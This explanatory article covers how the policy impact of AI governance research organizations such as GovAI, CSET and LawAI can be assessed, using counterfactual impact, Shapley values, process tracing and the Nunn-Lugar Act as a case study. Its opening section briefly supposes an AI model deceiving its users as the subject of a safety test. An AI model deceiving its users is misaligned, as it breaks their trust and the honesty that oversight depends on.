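# Assessing the policy impact of AI governance research organizations

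## AI governance research organizations and why their impact is assessed

AI governance research organizations are think tanks, university centers and nonprofits whose main product is research and advice on how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence (AI). *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy's late-2020 review of its grants in the field, defines governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. Researchers in the neighboring field of technical safety try to make AI systems themselves reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. If technical researchers looked for a way to test whether a model is deceiving its users, governance researchers might ask who should have to run that test, who should see the result, and what should follow if the model fails.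 Much of the governance work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Most of these organizations rely on donations and give their research away. A company eventually runs out of money if nobody wants what it sells, but a think tank can keep receiving donations even if nobody needs its advice. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, lists such poor feedback loops among the reasons why donations often fail to reach the work that would do the most good. Assessments of policy impact are meant to provide this missing feedback.

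### Four examples

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, moved its British office from Oxford to London in 2025 and writes for both governments and frontier developers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers studied questions such as whether a 100-megawatt data center costs less in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States (the totals were similar) and how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They also give companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out which risks it will not accept and how it will avoid them. Training is GovAI's other main activity. In 2025 it hosted 81 people on three-month fellowships and supported 15 scholars in year-long posts. It also lends some staff to bodies such as the British science ministry.

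The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019 and works mainly for US national security policymakers. It specializes in data. CSET's *Who We Are* mentions nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, public trackers and maps, and English translations of foreign documents on AI. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which analysts reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see how China's commercial firms and military work together. CSET staff also testify before Congress and brief officials in private.

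The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) often works more closely with the text of legislation. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes model legislation that its lawyers drafted, reviews of proposed policy, and briefings for legislative staff in the United States. In Europe, its staff are writing a legal commentary with the University of Cambridge on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. A separate team studies longer-term ideas, such as requiring AI agents to refuse illegal actions.

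The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a borderline AI governance research organization because it mainly trains people. It finds specialists in AI and biotechnology, teaches them how policy work is done, and helps them find policy jobs. According to the terms posted on a Rutgers University jobs site, fellows receive one to two years of funding, at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, for a full-time role in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a Washington think tank.

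### Who pays

Coefficient Giving argues that donors should fund such work because private competition leaves safety and governance underfunded. The rewards for a more capable model come quickly and go to the company that built it, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving was CSET's main funder from early on, and a grant increase that CSET announced in 2021 took the center's total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its supporters for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and much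 of it goes to work on threats to humanity's survival. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give, and Coefficient Giving provided some of its early operating support.

Outsiders cannot always see who funds these organizations. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, puts grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024 at $30.1 million, of which $11.8 million came from Good Ventures. The next two funders listed, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings don't show whose money it was. LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors without naming them. Where funders are named, the same one keeps appearing, so a misjudgment by that funder can distort the size of several organizations at once.

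### From published report to reduced harm

Evaluators distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact, though people often call all three "impact". An output is what an organization produces, such as a report or a trained fellow. An outcome is what other people then do differently. Impact, in the strict sense, is the resulting change in the world. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization expects its work to lead to its goal. In GovAI's theory of change, analysis leaves decision-makers better informed, and training eases the shortage of expertise inside decision-making institutions.

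Suppose a think tank publishes a report recommending that outside auditors check frontier developers' safety tests. Anyone can count published reports, because publication leaves a complete record. GovAI, for example, lists 28 papers and reports for 2025. Readership is harder to establish. The think tank knows how many people downloaded the report and who came to the briefing, but it doesn't know who opened the file, and it will never hear about an official who learned the main idea from a colleague's summary.

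Some months later, a parliamentary committee cites the report in a footnote. A reference like this in a law, official report or other policy document is called a policy citation. It is a convenient proxy indicator, meaning something evaluators can count in place of influence they cannot observe directly. But the footnote would look the same whether the committee changed its mind after reading the report or wanted support for a view it already held. Other proxies involve more judgment. Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* gives the percentage of the Australian industry department's AI guidelines that were "co-written or influenced" by the institute. This single percentage combines co-writing, which documents can confirm, with influence, which is a matter of opinion.

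A proxy is most useful when someone can check it against the real goal. In its grants against lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving often uses the amount of lead in spices and paint as a proxy, because population statistics take longer to change. In Bangladesh, after the food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Nobody can take a comparable measurement to check whether policy citations of AI governance research have made AI safer.

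In the example, the legislature now writes an audit requirement into law. The wording is public, so an evaluator can compare it with the report, but by this stage companies, officials and other advocacy groups have all worked on the draft. A regulator must then enforce the requirement, which takes staff who understand the audits and are willing to open a case against a large company. LawAI puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the government bodies that oversee the industry, at roughly $10 million.

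Adoption can also come well before enforcement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, came out in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to LawAI, the powers to enforce the Act's rules on such models apply only from the latter part of 2026. For more than a year, anyone assessing the organizations that worked on the code could examine its text and signatories but had almost no enforcement record to examine.

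Reduced harm, the last step, is the hardest to observe, because the harms that most concern the field are rare. In a report that GovAI published in December 2025, Luca Righetti considered a future in which AI systems help many more science graduates to synthesize dangerous pathogens and plan attacks with them. He estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If the audit law prevented that entire rise, it would save those 12,000 lives a year on average, and the chance of a decade without any such epidemic would be about 98.5% (0.9985 to the tenth power). If the law did nothing, the chance would still be about 90.4% (0.99 to the tenth power). A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence that the law works, raising the odds by a factor of only about 1.09. Righetti's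 figures are highly uncertain, as he and his reviewers acknowledged, but the difficulty does not depend on their precision.

Very few cases outside AI come close to having every step from research to outcome documented. Open Philanthropy's example is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. As the Soviet Union broke apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, and Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report for it on the control of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where they presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". The two senators introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft, and by 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 nuclear warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

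Even this record has gaps. In a passage quoted in an Open Philanthropy footnote, Carter recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Inspectors can also count dismantled warheads, but whether dismantling them prevented a theft or an explosion remains a guess.

### Three separate questions

Anyone who judges an organization by its effect on policy has to find out whether policy changed, whether the organization caused the change, and whether the change was good. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two, though people often argue as if it did.

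Policy changes are often a matter of record, but sometimes success means keeping a proposal from becoming law. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and LawAI briefed congressional staff on the proposal's legal problems, including a possible conflict with the Senate rule that limits what a budget bill may contain. The Senate removed the moratorium, so the episode left no trace in the statute book, although for the moratorium's opponents it was one of the main events of the year.

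The main difficulty is establishing causation. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Owen Daniels of CSET called parts of it promising in light of CSET's earlier recommendations to the government. This overlap is equally consistent with officials taking CSET's advice, hearing the same ideas from others, or thinking of them independently. The problem also arises with the European code. GovAI's Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting it, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the legal side of its safety and security chapter. Both were clearly involved, but a donor can't tell from this how different the code would have been without one of them.

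Whether a policy change was good depends partly on values and partly on forecasts that nobody can make with confidence. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but Open Philanthropy pointed out that it might also increase that risk by giving an advantage to developers in states with lower safety standards. An organization may therefore have a strong claim to have caused a policy that did harm.

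### Who asks, and what they want to know

Donors ask about impact because they have to decide where the next grant goes. They care less about an organization's past success than about what it would do with more money, and they usually have to decide before the later steps of the chain have happened. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to the entrepreneurs it advises. Its researchers had interviewed fellows and people around them in Washington. They reported that every fellow had found a placement, but thought it was too early to evaluate with confidence how the fellowship affected fellows' careers, let alone policy.

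The organizations want to learn which of their activities work and to raise money. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni went on to do and plans to use it to choose and support future fellows. The organizations' annual reports serve both purposes, and GovAI and LawAI each follow their review of the year with directions for donating. Such reports are likely to describe outputs accurately but overstate influence.

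Critics also ask how much influence these organizations have, because they worry that a few rich donors with a particular view of AI are buying influence over public policy. A large estimate strengthens both a critic's warning about a think tank's influence over lawmakers and the think tank's own appeal for funds. Agreement between the two sides that an organization is powerful is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

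Job-seekers are the largest group by far. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every fellow it hosted. Applicants want to know whether a year in this work would do any good and whether it would help their careers, but the material available to them is mostly about careers. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on a job board of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and working lives, lists building skills and testing one's fit for a career path under "routes to impact". The notice also advertises a 100% placement rate, which gives applicants good reason to expect a post in Washington but doesn't show what they could change once there.

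## Counterfactual impact and shared credit

To claim that an organization caused a policy is to claim that things would have gone differently without it. Its counterfactual impact is the size of that difference. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as the value of the world with the organization minus the value of the world without it. For a single policy that either passes or fails, this becomes:

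Counterfactual impact = V × (p₁ − p₀)

An organization's expected impact is V(p₁ − p₀), where V is the value of the policy, p₁ is the probability that it passes with the organization's work, and p₀ is the probability that it passes without it. If a reform is worth 100 units of whatever the evaluator cares about, and a think tank raises its chances from 20% to 35%, the think tank's expected impact is 15 units. Once the reform has passed, an evaluator can set p₁ to 1, but p₀ remains a guess. V is negative if the policy does more harm than good.

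### Earlier policies and better policies

Many policies would have arrived sooner or later in any case. An organization that only brings one forward has a different formula:

Counterfactual impact = value per year × years gained

Bringing a reform worth 10 units a year forward by three years is worth 30 units. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) applies this method to a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff valued use of the drug at $54 billion a year, in the funder's own unit of benefit, and assumed that the grant would bring it forward by one year. Multiplying by a 40% chance of success and dividing by $7 million in costs gave a return of about 3,000 to one. More than a year later, they thought three years would have been a better estimate because the researcher had few other sources of funding.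 Changing only that estimate would triple the return.

How much sooner a policy change came because of an organization's work may be easier to discuss than how much credit the organization deserves. In the comments on *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), by Joey of the nonprofit Charity Science, a Founders Pledge researcher recalled asking policy organizations how much credit they deserved for a particular change and not knowing what answers like "40%" meant. The researcher found it more useful to ask when the change would have come without the organization's work, although this question is also very difficult.

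Other organizations change what a policy contains. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, treats influence on content as its own category of policy impact, separate from changes in officials' attitudes or procedures. The formula is:

Counterfactual impact = value of the version that passed − value of the version that would otherwise have passed

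Suppose a legislature is certain to pass an audit law. A strict version, in which the regulator picks the auditors, is worth 100 units, and a weak version, in which the companies pick them, is worth 40. An organization that raises the chance of the strict version from 30% to 50% has an expected impact of (100 − 40) × 0.2 = 12 units. The work of GovAI and LawAI on the European code of practice is probably a similar case, since some code would presumably have appeared without them.

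### Attribution and contribution

Attribution credits a particular organization with a policy change, or with a stated share of it. Contribution is the weaker claim that the organization was one of the causes that together produced the change. The evaluation consultancy Itad (2018) describes contribution analysis as a way to assess cause and effect when an experiment is not practical. The evaluator assembles a causal story from existing evidence, looks for its weak points, gathers more evidence and revises the story.

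TASO's *contribution analysis* gives four conditions for inferring that an organization contributed to a result, taken from John Mayne, who devised the method. The organization must have a reasoned theory of change and have carried out the activities it planned. Evidence must show that the expected chain of results occurred. The evaluator must have examined other influences, and either shown that they made no significant difference or recognized their share in the result.

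An organization can meet all four conditions and still have a counterfactual impact of zero if someone else would otherwise have done the same work. Contribution analysis can therefore support the claim that a think tank helped produce a law, but a donor who wants to know what the money bought still needs an estimate of p₀.

### Two organizations and one reform

Take a reform worth 100 units, and two organizations, A and B, that both worked for it.

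Suppose organizations A and B could each have won the reform alone. Without A, B would still have won it, so A's counterfactual impact is 0. B's is likewise 0, although there would have been no reform if neither had acted. This is overdetermination, in which several causes were each enough to produce the same result. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz at roughly the same time.

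Now suppose the reform needed both A to draft the bill and B to win over a hostile committee. It fails if either is missing, so each can claim 100 units, and the claims sum to 200 for a reform worth 100.

According to the forum essay *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, both claims are correct but should not be added together. Each compares the actual world with one in which only A or only B is missing. To find their joint impact, an evaluator has to remove both at once, which gives 100.

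Joey worries about each organization reporting its own figure to donors. In one example, a person donates $1,000 after contact with four organizations, each of which spent $500 to bring that donor in. Each organization reports raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result so that the shares always sum to the total. To calculate it, list every order in which the participants could have joined, record how much the total rises when each one joins, and average each participant's figures over all the orders. In general notation, participant i in a group of n receives:

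φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every possible group S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is what that group could achieve alone, and |S| is the number of its members. With only two participants the formula is much shorter:

φ(A) = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

If either organization alone was enough to secure the reform, v(A), v(B) and v(A and B) are all 100, and A's value is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. If the reform needed both, v(A) and v(B) are 0 and v(A and B) is 100, so A's value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. B's value is also 50 in both cases.

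Four conditions uniquely determine the formula. The shares must sum to the total, equivalent participants must receive equal shares, a participant who never adds anything must receive nothing, and a participant's share in two separate projects taken together must equal the sum of their shares in each. For A and B, the first two conditions are enough to give each a share of 50.

Shares are unequal when participants are not interchangeable. Suppose a reform needs one drafting organization and at least one of two similar campaign groups. The three can join in six possible orders. The drafter completes the required combination in four of them, and each campaign group does so in one. The drafter therefore receives 66.7 units and the campaign groups 16.7 each. Sempere reaches the same split for an employer with one job and two qualified applicants.

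| What a reform worth 100 needed | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two organizations | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both of two organizations | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| A drafter and either of two campaign groups | 100 for the drafter, 0 for each campaign group | 100 | 66.7 for the drafter, 16.7 for each campaign group |
| Any 50 of the 100 groups that took part | 0 | 0 | 1 |

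The bottom row comes from the Founders Pledge researcher, who used it to argue against dividing credit at all. A donor who funded one of the 100 groups changed nothing, yet a system of shares would record one unit of success.

### Which measure donors should use

The argument for Shapley values is that donors who each maximize their own counterfactual impact can do worse as a group. In an example Sempere borrows from an earlier discussion, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. If both choose the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, compared with 10 for a small project. But the two small projects would have yielded 20 units in total. The Shapley value of joining the large project is only 7.5 units per donor, so donors who maximized Shapley value would choose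 the small ones.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate, but others dispute this. A reply under the essay on agents acting in concert points out that Alice could also talk to Bob. Persuading him to switch would gain 5 units, so an ordinary counterfactual comparison would favor doing it. The same reply describes a donor who can make a project worth $1 billion succeed by giving $2. If the donor deserves only a billionth of the credit, the gift seems to be worth $1, so the donor keeps the money.

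Alice runs into the same problem if Bob has already paid for half of the large project and cannot get his money back. She adds 15 units by completing it and 10 by funding a small project. Halving the 15 to 7.5 would lead her to choose the small project, which adds less. A defender of Shapley values could argue that Bob should no longer count as a participant because his payment is now a fixed fact, but that leaves Alice as the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

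Shapley values also depend on how the evaluator counts participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that provides vaccines and a nonprofit whose reminders bring in 500,000 more people. The nonprofit's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. An evaluator of AI policy would have to decide whether to count the US Congress as one participant or 535.

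For deciding on the next grant, the plain counterfactual is the better guide, as long as the donor accounts for how others will react and evaluates interdependent grants together. In an example that a commenter from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours gave under Joey's essay, research costs $6, outreach based on it costs another $6, and the two together raise $10 for charity, though neither raises anything alone. A small donor who knows that the research will go ahead should pay for the outreach, because $6 then raises $10. A donor who would have to pay for both should pay for neither, because $12 would raise only $10. Coefficient Giving funds so many AI governance organizations that it will often be in the second donor's position. Shapley values are more useful afterward, when a funder wants to divide credit among its grantees without counting one success several times.

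In practice, funders mix the two approaches. For a grant to develop a cheaper test for lead in paint, Open Philanthropy made a counterfactual estimate by multiplying the yearly benefit by eight years of speed-up. It then multiplied the result by 10%, because regulators and advocates would deserve most of the credit for putting the test to use. Its staff thought anything from 5% to 20% was plausible, so the final estimate could be half or twice as large. In a separate calculation on chicken welfare campaigns, Open Philanthropy gave a group 80% of the credit for national successes and 10% for global ones, and acknowledged that such figures involve "highly uncertain judgment calls".

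### Why attribution is hard in policy

These calculations assume that somebody knows which organizations were necessary. This is rarely true in policy, for several reasons that affect different terms of the formula.

p₀ is hard to estimate when many actors are at work. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt discuss the US health care reform of 2010. Advocates had spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and academics at Dartmouth College had separately shown how to contain costs. To find p₀ for any one group, an evaluator would have to know how all the others would have adjusted to its absence. Yet On Think Tanks' *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025) reports that 77% of the think tanks in a global survey claimed to have directly influenced specific policy outcomes. Many of those claims may be true in the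 sense that the think tank contributed to the outcome.

Long lags mainly obscure the number of years gained. Siar cites an estimate that research findings take 17 years on average to reach policy and practice. In that time other researchers publish and governments change, so we can only guess when the policy would have arrived anyway. V also depends on how long a policy lasts after adoption. Teles and Schmitt note that the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous at the time, gradually unraveled over the following years.

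When decisions are made confidentially, it can be hard to tell how many years sooner a policy came because of an organization's work, even when the lag is short. joshcmorrison (2023), who runs the health advocacy nonprofit 1Day Sooner, described in *joshcmorrison's Quick takes* its campaign for the World Health Organization to move faster on prequalifying a malaria vaccine, which was required before deployment. The group used an opinion article and journalists' questions to try to build public pressure, and expected to wait until at least January. The approval came a few days before Christmas, and the group could not tell whether it had made any difference. Insiders know more, but they often have reason to flatter the organization. Founders Pledge therefore gives most weight to well-informed people with a motive to play an organization down, such as its rivals. Process tracing, which tests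 a causal claim against documents, dates and testimony from each step, can help where such records exist.

Officials sometimes use research to justify choices they have already made, which makes p₀ look lower than it was. Siar describes Carol Weiss's "tactical model", in which policymakers use studies to delay action, evade criticism or avoid responsibility for unpopular results. An evaluator then finds a report and a matching policy, although p₀ was already close to p₁. But a minister who has privately decided may still need an authoritative report to persuade colleagues, in which case the report did make the policy more likely.

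Both p₁ and p₀ are uncertain because major laws are rare and nobody can rerun the vote. Campaigners for US climate legislation used much the same strategy as the health care campaign, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. An organization that raises a bill's chances from 5% to 15% has done well, but the bill will still fail 85% of the time. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge whole portfolios and organizations' long-term ability more than single campaigns. This evens out some of the luck but doesn't reveal p₀, so an organization that joins campaigns that would have won anyway will still have an excellent record.

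Replaceability raises p₀, often without leaving any evidence. If another organization would have stepped in, the right comparison is with a world in which it does so, even if it actually did nothing because the work was already being done. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high impact climate philanthropy* distinguishes replaceable money from replaceable activity. Money is replaceable if another funder would fill the gap a week later, and activity is replaceable if a grant pays for the "1001st voice" making the same argument in a policy debate.

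Funders occasionally estimate the chance that another funder would have supported the same work. GiveWell's *Recruiting Policymakers from LICs to the Policymakers Lab* (2025), which describes a grant to a University of Warwick project, reports that Open Philanthropy saw a 75% chance that it would have made the same grant if it had received the proposal. On that estimate, there was at most a one-in-four chance that the work depended on GiveWell's money. If Open Philanthropy would have funded the project, GiveWell's grant freed Open Philanthropy's money for something else. GiveWell was not very concerned about this, because it expected that money to go to other cost-effective grants.

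An early organization can also have more impact than its own work suggests. The Founders Pledge researcher gives the example of campaigns for air pollution rules on coal plants. The Clean Air Task Force and others started these campaigns in the 1990s, and they later attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from Bloomberg. Without them, environmental groups might have spent their efforts on something much worse.

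In AI governance, some of an organization's work is probably easier to replace than the rest. Several groups could have briefed Senate staff on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but fewer had the data and staff to do CSET's review of Chinese defense contracts. Individual officials may also be replaceable, since they usually won their posts over other qualified candidates.

### Blocking a bad bill

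The formula also works for an organization that opposes a harmful bill, but V is then negative. If a bill would do 100 units of harm and an organization lowers the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 20%, the impact is −100 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 30 units of harm avoided. If the bill fails but returns and passes two years later, the organization has delayed it by two years, and the formula for timing applies. If the sponsors soften the bill to get it through, the formula for content applies.

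Stachowiak and Gutierrez observe in *When the Best Offense is a Good Defense* that frameworks for evaluating advocacy have paid less attention to defense. The evidence for defense is also thinner, because it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a bill was narrowly stopped or never taken seriously. Since most proposals fail anyway, a typical bad bill's baseline chance of passing, p₀, is already low. If a bill would cause 100 units of harm, an organization that cuts its chance of passing from 4% to 1% has prevented 3 units of expected harm, but it may report that it defeated a bill that would have caused 100.

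Overdetermination is also likely to be more common in defense. A US bill normally has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president. Its supporters need to succeed at every stage, and several of them may each be able to claim the full value, while opponents need to stop it at only one. If A has persuaded a committee chair to shelve the bill and B has secured a firm promise of a veto, either may be enough. In that case, each has a counterfactual impact of 0 and a Shapley value of 50.

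Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* mentions several informal claims that online advocacy groups had an extremely rapid effect in halting the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US copyright bill. To test such a claim, an evaluator needs an estimate of the bill's chances of passing before the campaign began. For the moratorium on state AI laws, useful evidence would include vote counts and dated forecasts from before LawAI and the other opponents briefed Senate staff. Such forecasts are more reliable than later recollections because the forecasters did not yet know the outcome.

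## Tracing a policy back to research

Making a law usually leaves evidence, such as drafts, emails, meeting notes and the memories of the people involved. Process tracing uses this evidence to test a claim about what caused a single event. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, which helps to tell one explanation from another. He pays close attention to the order of events and argues that researchers have to describe each step accurately before they can explain how one led to the next.

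### How the method works

The evaluator first writes down the claimed chain of events. In the earlier example, a think tank's report recommended outside audits of frontier developers' safety tests. The claim might be that the think tank sent its report to a ministry, that an official drafting the bill read it and added an audit clause because of it, and that the clause stayed in the bill until the final vote.

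The next step is to list the evidence each link should have left behind. If the official read the report before writing the clause, the ministry should hold a copy of the report, or a record of a briefing on it, that predates the first draft containing the clause. If the report changed the official's mind, there may be an earlier draft without the clause. It helps to make this list before opening the files, because almost any document can look like confirmation afterwards.

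The evaluator then searches for these traces and for those that rival explanations would leave. If the official took the idea from a foreign law, for example, the files might contain a translation of that law, and the clause might share its wording.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Failing the test refutes the claim, but passing it doesn't prove the claim. For example, a think tank's report cannot be the source of an audit clause that was already in a March draft if the think tank first showed anyone the report in May.

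A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Passing the test nearly proves the claim, but failing it only weakens the claim. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, compares such evidence to finding a murder suspect with a recently fired gun. Most murderers presumably get rid of the gun, so a suspect without one could still be guilty. A memo in which the official recommends the audit clause and cites the report as the reason would be a smoking gun, but the ministry might never release it.

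Collier's scheme has two other tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a friendly remark about the think tank in a minister's speech, makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind. Collier treats the four categories as a rough guide, since the same document can be weak or strong evidence depending on what the researcher already knows. In a 2019 addendum, he also cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other, so the official may have read both the foreign law and the report.

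Process tracing can also test individual links in a contribution analysis, which covers an organization's whole theory of change. Outcome harvesting starts with changes that have already happened, such as a new law or a company's revised safety policy. The evaluator works backward to determine whether the organization contributed, then checks the answer with people outside it. This suits policy work whose results nobody could have predicted. But the method covers only changes that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how often the organization tried and failed.

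### The tests as probabilities

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the tests easier to compare:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the organization influenced the policy, divided by the probability of finding it if the organization did not.

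In an example with invented figures, an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a think tank influenced a law, or odds of 1 to 4. The evaluator then finds that a committee document cites the think tank's report. If such a citation is twice as likely when the think tank influenced the law as when it didn't, the odds become 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. If the evaluator had instead found a paragraph of the report word for word in the law, and that was thirty times as likely with influence as without it, the original odds would become 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88%.

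An evaluator who finds both a copied paragraph and a citation can multiply the odds by 60, giving a probability of about 94%, only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. An official who copies a paragraph may well cite its source, so the citation adds little once the evaluator has found the copied paragraph.

A failed hoop test has a likelihood ratio close to zero. Suppose a search of the ministry's files would find a copy of the report 95% of the time if the report had influenced the law, and 50% of the time if it had not. Finding no copy would multiply the odds of influence by 0.1 (5% divided by 50%), lowering the probability from the original 20% to about 2%. Finding a copy would multiply the odds by only 1.9, slightly less than the citation would.

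Evidence of influence is stronger the less often it would appear without influence. As MandE NEWS's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* points out, an uncommon smoking gun is more persuasive than a common one. Identical wording is weaker evidence if it is a standard legal phrase, or if it came to both documents from a third. The think tank might even have copied it from a draft that the ministry had sent out for comment.

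An 88% probability of influence is the chance that there was any influence, not the share of the credit. Copied wording is strong evidence of who shaped a law's content, but much weaker evidence of why the legislature passed it.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects participants', foundations' and historians' accounts of the 1991 Act. The claim to test is that the Carnegie-funded study by Ash Carter and his Harvard colleagues led Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

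| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup in Moscow, Senator Nunn meets Gorbachev and concludes that the US must help |
| Late October | Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, asks senators for help with storing and dismantling warheads |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin drop their $1 billion plan for aid to the Soviet Union |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar, and drafting of a new bill begins |
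| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing for 16 senators at a breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate adopts the bill by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President Bush signs it |

One version of the claim, that the study gave Nunn the idea, fails a hoop test because the plan he dropped six days before Carter's briefing already included help with dismantling Soviet arms. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* reported the defeat at the time, so this part of the sequence doesn't rest on anyone's memory. Carnegie's influence may go back further than the study, because Nunn and Lugar had met Carter and his colleagues at earlier Carnegie-sponsored meetings.

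A more modest claim, that the study helped to revive the plan, passes its hoop tests. An evaluator who knew only the publication date might have concluded that it failed them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, Harvard released the study on Thursday 21 November, two days after the drafting began. The senators knew the study's findings when drafting began only because Carter had briefed them privately.

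The strongest evidence that the study shaped the Act's text is that Carter helped write it. In a book with William Perry, who led a parallel research team at Stanford, Carter recalled staying behind after the first briefing to draft the bill with three Senate aides. He had an interest in telling this story, but a Cato Institute paper attacking the program also described him as involved in its creation. Still, he could have helped draft the bill without including the study's recommendations. Soskis left that question open and suggested reading the study or interviewing the aides. A distinctive proposal that appeared in both the study and the Act, but not in the abandoned plan, would be close to conclusive evidence of the study's influence.

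Nunn's remark about the study's "astounding effect" comes from a 1995 speech that the Clinton White House published. The remark is more persuasive because politicians have little reason to credit outsiders for their laws. But Nunn was speaking at a conference on how science and technology could make the world more stable, and offered Carter's work as an example. He also misremembered the dates, putting the defeat of the first plan in late September and the study in early November. That would have left more than a month for other causes to have an effect, but the actual gap was six days.

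Other participants made similar slips. Carter and Perry's book places the first briefing in Nunn's office and the drafting that followed in Lugar's. It also dates the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day.

Soskis notes that several accounts treat the failed bill as a scientific "control", because the new bill, with many of the same provisions, passed only weeks later. Nunn and Lugar called the reversal the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever experienced. But other things changed besides the briefing. The sponsors halved the proposed sum, dropped the money for transporting emergency food and medicine, and presented the bill as a matter of national security instead of foreign aid. Carter and Perry also described some horse-trading at the breakfast, about which Nunn swore Carter to secrecy. Some senators may therefore have changed sides for reasons that outsiders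 cannot check.

The bill had also gained a Republican sponsor, Lugar, but accounts differ on how. Nunn's aide Richard Combs wrote that Carter's briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to join Nunn. If so, Lugar's support was one of the study's effects. Lugar recalled that he had already been following the issue and approached Nunn himself, which would make his support a separate cause.

The Soviet visitors are another plausible cause. One American arms control expert told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that "none of this would have happened without Russian involvement". NTI, a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, says senators heard from both the visiting Russians and the outside experts (NTI 2012). The two explanations are compatible, since the visitors may have convinced senators of the danger while the study offered a way to deal with it.

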